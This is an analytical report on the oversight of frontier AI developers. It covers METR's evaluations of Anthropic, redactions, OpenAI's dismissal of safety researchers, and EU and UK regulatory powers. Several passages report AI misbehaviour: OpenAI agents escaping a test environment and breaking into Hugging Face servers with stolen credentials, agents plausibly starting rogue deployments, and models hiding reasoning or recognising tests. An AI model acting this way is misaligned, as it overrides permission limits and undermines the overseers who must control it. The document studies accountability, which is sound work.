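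ONR's strategy doesn't by itself put inspectors under pressure. ONR says it will still make its decisions independently, including when it relies on assessments by foreign regulators. Whether inspectors come under pressure will depend on mundane matters, such as how their managers measure their performance. An inspector will be discouraged from asking awkward questions if her annual review counts the permits she issued on time, but much less so if it also counts the serious problems she found. The nine principles include ways for companies to seek a second opinion, which seems a sensible protection against unreasonable inspectors, provided that an inspector who turns out to be right doesn't suffer because a company complained about her.

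### METR's dependence on goodwill

METR has no licensing power and needs companies to give it access. When it published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026, it was unusually open about how this affected its work.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for the pilot, and METR wrote a private report for each. METR then published a report on the industry without needing the companies' approval, though they could decide which of their non-public information it included. This was progress because companies had previously required METR to submit some of its evaluations for approval.

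METR let each company leave silently at any point before the company had approved the use of its non-public information, which limits what readers can learn from the list of participants. Suppose six companies join such a pilot and any company with a bad private report withdraws. The public would see only the companies with good reports and would not know that any others had left. Nothing in METR's account suggests that this happened, but outsiders could not tell if it had.

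Companies could also redact non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and some interesting details that supported its main claims did not appear.

METR sometimes held back unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR explained that its work relies on strong working relationships with these companies.

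Each of these choices is defensible, since any careful author leaves out claims that are both doubtful and marginal. But applying this standard only to criticism would be misleading. If METR had ten marginal findings about a company, five flattering and five not, and left out only the unflattering ones, every sentence in its report would be true, but the company would look better than it should. It would help readers to know whether METR held praise to the same standard.

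METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations, and the report partly supports this. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. So the pressure didn't prevent a conclusion that was unwelcome to the companies, though it may have affected which details METR included. METR at least describes its constraints so that readers can adjust for them, and most evaluators give readers much less information.

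All of these constraints also apply to unpaid evaluators, who have to think about whether the company will invite them back.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, at least two of whom had worked on matters involving outside evaluators. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

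In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers, was METR's technical point of contact, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

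METR's access was already a political issue. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period. It also asked whether OpenAI had refused to provide any information that METR or Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had requested.

OpenAI dismissed the three researchers on 1 October. It told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). OpenAI also said that its work required a high degree of trust, but it did not publicly identify the information.

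The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the investigation began after an article in early September about a design for OpenAI's new Astra model that made the model's reasoning harder for humans to read. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the three researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this purpose, but the company said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

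The researchers deny breaking any rules. In a letter published on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and said their firing was chilling OpenAI's open culture. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firing to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They had argued inside the company for keeping models' reasoning readable and for giving outside auditors access.

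Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak said the company told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

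The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect the design of its models, and a rule against sending design details to outsiders in disappearing messages would be reasonable. It had also recently had a security scare, when an engineer was arrested on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. But the company has made a serious accusation without giving enough detail for anyone to assess it, and the people it accused were working closely with outside evaluators.

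Even if the dismissals were justified, they could put pressure on other employees. If OpenAI had explained which rule the researchers broke, their colleagues would know how to avoid breaking it. Because it didn't, an employee who wants to answer METR's questions can't tell which answers could get them dismissed, and the easiest precaution is to say less.

This matters to a reviewer who relies on interviews. Suppose, as before, that one in ten employees knows that a statement in the safety case is wrong and would say so, which gives her about a 65% chance of finding the error in ten interviews. If half of those employees become afraid to speak, her chance falls to about 40%. Nobody would have refused her an interview or lied to her, and the frightened employees' shorter answers would look like ordinary ignorance.

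OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It could reduce the chilling effect by writing down what employees may tell those assessors and through which channels, and by giving written reasons when it disciplines someone for breaking the rules. This would also protect its secrets, because people follow clear rules more reliably than vague ones. Whistleblower laws also protect employees, but usually only after the employer has retaliated.

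### Changing who chooses and pays reviewers

Proposals for outside review of frontier AI often let the developer hire the reviewer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a group of proposals in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private independent verification organisations to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed one version and the policy analyst Dean Ball another. Supporters argue that these organisations would understand the technology better than a government agency and that competition would keep them competent.

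The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certification would help companies in court but not fully shield them from liability. A California bill that would have given certified developers such a shield failed.

The Institute objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. The Gujarat trial strongly supports this objection. Under the old audit system, licensed private auditors competed for work and could be decertified, yet 29% of audits falsely reported compliance. Competition kept prices down, partly because auditors could save money by not taking measurements.

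Pooled funding removes the developer's power to withhold a fee from a critical reviewer. Every developer would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing power, and an independent body would pay the reviewers. If ministers can cut the pool each year, reviewers face political pressure instead of commercial pressure. A legislature could reduce that pressure by fixing the levy for several years at a time. The Gujarat trial doesn't show how well a levy would work, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

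Random assignment stops the developer from choosing a lenient reviewer, so a reputation for leniency no longer brings a reviewer work. It requires enough qualified reviewers to draw from. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions. If Connecticut licenses five verifiers and three of them consult for a developer, only two are left for the draw. Random assignment also takes no account of which reviewer knows the system best, and that knowledge matters more when reviewing a frontier model than when inspecting a chimney.

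Fixed terms could reduce this pressure. A reviewer assigned to a developer for a single three-year term has time to learn how the company works and no renewal to gain by pleasing it. But a term limit does little on its own. Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three years at a plant, and firms could still profit from a reputation that would win them work at the next plant. A fixed term protects a public official only if a court will enforce it, as Hanson's dismissal showed.

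The Institute itself proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessment of the risk. Unlike the other remedies, this gives the reviewer a reason to want the right answer, because an insurer that is too generous to a dangerous company eventually loses money. Insurers can also refuse to pay a company that misled them when it applied, which gives the company a reason to be honest.

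An insurer loses only what it has promised to pay, which weakens its incentive to prevent larger losses. Suppose a developer has a policy that covers up to $1 billion and a model with a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. A precaution costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. It would save the public $500 million a year on average but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. Insurance should therefore work better for frequent, moderate harms than for the catastrophes that frontier safety cases mostly address. Insurers also compete for customers, and may win more of them by asking fewer questions.

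| Remedy | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The developer's control over fees | Control over the pool, and over access |
| Random assignment | The developer's choice of reviewer | Control over access, and over deadlines |
| Fixed terms without renewal | The hope of reappointment, and dismissal if courts enforce the term | Control over budgets and access |
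| Compulsory insurance | Some of the reward for being lenient | Competition for customers, and control over access |

Combining remedies would work better than using any one alone, as Duflo and colleagues argue about their own reforms. A regulator could draw reviewers at random from a qualified list, pay them from a levy, appoint them for a single fixed term and repeat a sample of their factual checks. It could also pause the deadline whenever the company owes the reviewer an answer, so that delay doesn't help the company.

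Every remedy in the table leaves the developer in control of access. METR's compromises came mainly from that control, and neither a levy nor a lottery would have prevented them. A developer that must accept whichever reviewer the regulator sends can still give the reviewer only a slow laptop and a summary. Removing that control requires either putting reviewers inside the company on agreed terms or giving them a legal right to what they ask for.

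## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. In October 2026, Anthropic gave this status to six people from METR, along with company laptops and desks in its offices, though no law required it to. By then METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, and its access had grown considerably.

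### METR's first three reviews

METR's first review, in October 2025, concerned Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. It also saw the evidence that had persuaded Anthropic that Opus 4 was below one of the company's thresholds for autonomy. Anthropic staff answered METR's questions, including those on the assurance checklist.

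These exchanges improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published review lists 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's criticisms. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but its agreement about Opus 4.1 depended on information that Anthropic redacted. Readers could follow the argument about Opus 4 themselves, but had to rely on METR's judgment that it also covered Opus 4.1.

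METR's main disagreement with Anthropic concerned hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought it possible, though unlikely, that the model would pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing down any reasoning that would reveal them.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again read the unredacted version. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak. Its main worry was that the model might have realised that Anthropic was testing it, which would make good behaviour in the tests less reassuring. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

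Anthropic had revised its report, so METR published one review of the February version and another, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), of the March version. Readers can compare them to see how the criticism changed the company's argument.

In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research, though METR agreed with the claim itself. Besides the problems with the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially long before it could do all the research alone, which could also be dangerous.

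Anthropic's argument relied on private evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence in other collaborations, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. Redactions would have shown readers that something was missing, but Anthropic had summarised the evidence instead, so METR had no redactions to judge.

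Much of the support for METR's agreement in both spring reviews came from public facts. In March, this support came from the weeks of public use. In May, it came from METR's own tests and the lack of any report that the model had automated a key field of research. Private access helped METR find weak points in Anthropic's arguments, but METR's overall conclusions depended on that access much less than they would in November.

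### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. METR reviewed the section on automated research after reading the private version and many other internal records. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

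*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

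The public wording is equally accurate whether the true factor is 1.97 or 1.2. Botting's principle that testimony should preserve doubt applies here, because Anthropic expressed less doubt to the public than it had in private. The public sentence had no visible redactions, so only someone who had read both versions could notice the difference, which makes this one of the best examples of what inside access can achieve.

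### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

On 5 November, the same day as its review, METR published the results of a larger project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 person-days, compared with fewer than 80 for the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

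*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw at Anthropic: measurements from both main stages of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

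Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

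When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than rivals' models. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger.

Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made a lasting change in that rate look more likely. METR also learned when a model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

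METR estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October, but was very unsure. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

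In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day and a half may still have to wait a week for the result.

Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public learned nothing about the division. An embedded evaluator may get much further in a review than an outsider but still need the company's permission to finish it.

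### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had to withhold key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

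In its October 2025 review, METR had judged Anthropic's redactions by four tests. The same tests give very different results for the November assessment.

| Test | What it asks | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | A few marked passages about training, data and differences between models | Most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative |
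| Justification | Are its stated reasons good ones? | Yes: preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets | It might help other developers go faster, a reason the evaluators reported without endorsing |
| Balance | Is the company's interest weighed fairly against the public's interest in knowing? | Yes | Readers must rely on the evaluators "much more than would be ideal" |
| Materiality | Does the missing text matter to a disagreement with the company? | Only details about computing power and Opus 4.1 mattered to the assessment | It mattered to the main conclusions |

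The definition of a material redaction should be broader than the one METR originally used, which covered redactions that mattered to one of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. A redaction can also hide the reason an evaluator agrees, as the redaction of details about Opus 4.1 did, and readers need to know about that too. In practice, METR reported both kinds of redaction.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. By November METR had deeper access to Anthropic and could publish a smaller share of its important evidence. This was partly because of the subject, since evidence about how quickly a company improves its models is closer to a trade secret than evidence about whether a model behaves badly. But the problem is likely to recur, because a company that shows an evaluator its most sensitive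 records will also have the most to redact.

### The terms of October 2026

METR's approach to risk assessment, set out on 14 October, allows it to disclose whether a company has used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. This improved on the spring pilot, in which METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant.

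Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators the next day. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that METR's team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. It has given up any veto over what METR publishes, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

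If Anthropic interprets these categories narrowly, the new terms are much better than those of the November assessment, which let it redact any non-public information. But it isn't clear how much more METR could have published under the new terms. Estimates of algorithmic progress aren't obviously information about architecture, though a company's lawyers might argue that they are.

### The gap between evaluators and the public

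Suppose the manufacturer of the shutdown system lets an outside engineer, Elena, work in its laboratory. She reads the whole test log, including the five power failures that Clara never heard about, and publishes a one-page conclusion. The manufacturer redacts the test log because the log would reveal how the controller works.

Clara knows to refuse the system if Elena writes that it isn't safe enough, but if Elena writes that it is, Clara has to decide how much to trust that conclusion. Elena had access, but she may have regarded the review as a formality, as Anna did. She may have missed the difference between the test's faults and the plant's, as Ben did, or needed the manufacturer's goodwill, as David did. Access removes only one of the four reasons to discount her acceptance, and Clara can't investigate the other three by reading a redacted page.

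Clara is still better off than before. She now has to trust Elena instead of the manufacturer, and Elena has less reason to mislead her, because Elena doesn't profit if the plant buys the system. Inside access lets an evaluator learn much of what the company knows, but everyone else still knows less than the evaluator.

This matters more when the evidence is open to interpretation. If the redacted log simply records that the system missed all five power failures, Clara only has to trust Elena to report it honestly. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. The METR team was not unanimous, and a reader who saw the evidence might have agreed with the minority.

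METR concluded that the pace had probably doubled, but the published benchmark analysis can't settle this, since some reasonable versions of it showed almost no acceleration. The conclusion also rested on evidence that readers can't see.

METR's table of withheld evidence still helps because it shows readers what kinds of evidence exist. In Grossman's model, buyers could draw conclusions from a seller's silence because they knew the seller had counted the apples. But they could assume the worst only because the seller lost nothing by disclosing the number. Anthropic says that disclosure would help its competitors, which could be true whether the evidence showed research going 1.3 times as fast or three times as fast, so readers can't assume that a redaction hides bad news.

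A conclusion without its evidence is also easy to oversimplify. According to a summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary left out the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3.

### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra argues that the science is immature, that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure the risk. She concludes that evaluators should spend less time certifying companies' claims and more time producing evidence, as other scientists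 do. If evaluators published their evidence, outsiders would still have to trust that they weren't lying, but not that they had made the right judgement calls.

Cotra describes three benefits. Competitors could learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than employees from going faster, could help set safety standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

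The third benefit would help Clara most. If Elena had to publish the log and her calculations, an outside statistician could notice that she had forgotten to compare the faults. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the results about as well as Cotra could.

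Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information is kept private because malicious people could use it, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, conceded that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

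The misuse argument is convincing for some information, such as how to get past a model's safeguards, but has little to do with how fast a company's research is going. The argument about competitors is harder to assess. Cotra wants rivals to learn how to make models safe, while Anthropic doesn't want them to learn how to train models faster. A company can often publish the first kind of information and withhold the second, but measurements of accelerating research may reveal both a danger and what caused the speed-up.

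McCandlish's reason is therefore more than commercial. If faster AI research is dangerous, then helping five other companies speed up increases the danger. But a company that cared only about its profits would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive a company has without seeing what it removed.

Some of the withheld evidence is probably less useful to a rival than the rest. A competitor might learn where to spend its money from a detailed account of a bottleneck. It would learn less from an estimate that training methods had become, say, three times as efficient in a year, because it would know that this was possible but not how to do it. Companies and evaluators could negotiate redactions one by one and give each an expiry date. A rival would gain little from a year-old forecast. Readers could use it to check METR's judgement and decide how far to trust its next assessment,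 though it would come too late for anyone who has to make a decision now.

Security is a third reason for confidentiality. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information but considers both incidents near misses. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026) and limits who knows what. But redacting a published report doesn't protect the secrets on an evaluator's computers. The risk of theft is a better argument for giving fewer people access, or for keeping the records on the company's machines, than for telling the public less.

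### AI assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues think publication alone can't solve the problem, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to examine the private evidence and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues think that all frontier AI developers should begin with AAL-1, and that the leading ones should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, which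 aren't feasible yet, auditors would take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out serious deception.

METR's November assessment seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covered research across Anthropic and used records that few outsiders had seen. But Anthropic supplied those records, could decline requests, and cancelled a check halfway through.

These levels describe how confident the auditor can be, which may be very different from how confident readers can be. METR had less access in October 2025 than in November 2026, but readers of the earlier review could check much more of the evidence. It would help to give each audit a second grade for how much of its evidence is public. An evaluator could then report that its own access had improved without implying that everyone else's had improved as much.

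Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies give the full audit report to their boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the firms auditing public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If it could also read the unredacted evidence, it could judge METR's work without publishing Anthropic's secrets. This would provide much of Cotra's third benefit, though rivals and outside scientists would learn no more than they do now.

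### Whether closeness weakens independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. One member of the November team discussed a job with Anthropic during or before the work, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

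Embedding evaluators is likely to strengthen such ties. Someone who eats lunch with a team every day may find it harder to write that its safety work is inadequate. But the technician mentioned over lunch that the shutdown system froze if somebody updated it while the battery was charging, and an embedded evaluator might have heard this when an outside reviewer would not. Closeness can therefore improve an evaluator's access while weakening her willingness to doubt, so a company and an evaluator can't simply maximise access without watching for that effect.

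Evaluators' funding is a separate problem. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company pays the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no fee, but uses model access and tokens that AI companies provide for its evaluations, research and engineering. A team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its laptops and with its free tokens depends on the company operationally to some extent.

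METR's record is somewhat reassuring. Its criticisms became sharper as its access grew, and it published specific ones, including the miscounted survey answer and the calculation of 1.97. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left these out. After the November assessment, Cotra went further than METR's review and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

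But METR has agreed every time that the risk of catastrophe was low. It may well have been right, and the criticisms concerned Anthropic's arguments and wording. Nobody outside knows how METR would behave if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, because it has not publicly reached that conclusion in these reviews. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

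Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face. If two teams separately examined the same private evidence and reached the same conclusion, readers would have less reason to worry that it reflected one team's judgement or friendships. The second team would need to be competent and have a repeatable method. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

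More evaluators wouldn't remove Gyges's other objection, which is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. In their daily work, both kinds of reviewer sit among the staff and read internal records. But a bank examiner's right to be there comes from the law, so the bank can't cancel her check halfway through or send her home because it dislikes her report.

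## Legal powers to obtain information

A legislature could give reviewers of safety cases legal rights like a bank examiner's, so that their access did not depend on the company's goodwill. Reviewers could then demand documents, inspect or test the system, refuse permission until they get answers, and receive information from people inside the company.

The power to demand documents would have let Clara obtain the manufacturer's test log. The power to test the shutdown system herself would have let her cut the electricity and watch it fail. If the plant had needed her permission to install the system, the manufacturer would have had to satisfy her first. And if the technician who saw the system freeze had known a safe way to contact her, he might have told her about the battery.

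### Nuclear licensing in Britain

British nuclear inspectors have all four powers to some degree. Licence Condition 14 covers documents. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), the operator must have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design to decommissioning, and must give the regulator copies of any of this documentation that the regulator specifies. The regulator can also require the operator to submit the arrangements for approval, after which the operator can't change them without further approval.

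The guide directs inspectors to the records of the operator's own critics, such as the minutes of its nuclear safety committee and samples of its independent reviewers' reports. This is a clever use of the power to demand documents, because an inspector who doesn't know what is wrong with a safety case can find out what worried earlier reviewers. The guide also advises inspectors to ask staff whether they feel free to raise doubts. Under separate legislation, inspectors can enter a site, take measurements and require people to answer questions.

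The regulator's power to refuse permission gives operators a reason to provide information. The regulator can require that a reactor get its consent before restarting after a periodic shutdown. In 2018, EDF Energy shut down a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland, and inspections showed that its graphite core was cracking faster than expected. The reactor did not run again until the regulator accepted a new safety case in August 2020.

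Suppose a reactor earns £1 million a day and can't restart until the operator answers a question from the regulator. If the operator takes a month to answer, the delay costs it £30 million, and the regulator doesn't have to go to court or prove wrongdoing. If the reactor could keep running in the meantime, the operator would lose nothing by answering slowly. A licence therefore makes the regulator's scepticism costly to the operator, which Milgrom's argument about disclosure requires.

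However, an operator that gives a false answer can restart just as quickly as one that gives a true and reassuring answer. A regulator that can refuse permission therefore still needs penalties for false statements and a way to detect them.

### The European Union's powers over AI models

Companies can release general-purpose AI models in the European Union without a license. The European Commission enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office, which could engage with companies only informally until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office has been able to compel them since then.

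Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a company for the technical documentation it must keep, or any other information needed to assess whether it is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The company is responsible for any incorrect reply its lawyers send.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has requested isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

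The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out what access can include:

- the model's weights, meaning the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves
- source code and the infrastructure that runs the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees

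The company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make it switch off any logging of the officials' work. Otherwise, the company could see which tests the officials ran and prepare its next model for those tests.

These terms go well beyond those of METR's November assessment, in which Anthropic could decline individual requests. The Commission can appoint outside experts of its choice to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must consider any resources they share with AI companies and any contracts they have had with those companies over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator that relied on free model access from a developer might have trouble qualifying.

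Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request for information, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or withholding access to a model. The fine can apply to negligent as well as intentional violations. This should discourage companies from giving replies such as "we know of no discarded runs" without checking.

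Whether the fine deters deliberate deception depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of €40 billion, and therefore a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If it thinks the Commission has a 10% chance of discovering a false answer, the expected fine is at most €120 million. If a truthful answer would delay a model by a week, and the model earns €50 million a day, telling the truth would cost €350 million, so a company that cared only about money would lie. At a one in three chance of discovery, the expected fine would be €400 million, and the same company would tell the truth.

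### Amendments and early use

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, did not change the powers in Articles 91 and 92 or the maximum fine in Article 101 (amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The amendments did add powers over AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office can now inspect business premises, order a company to explain its systems, and order it to keep data that an investigation may need. It can also fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it fails to comply, which is up to about €5.5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion. A nuclear operator that withholds information similarly faces a penalty that grows over time.

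The articles on general-purpose models contain no comparable right to enter premises. This gap is odd because a company probably keeps the evidence about how it trained and tested its model on the same premises as the evidence about its chatbot.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies and covered security and copyright (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*).

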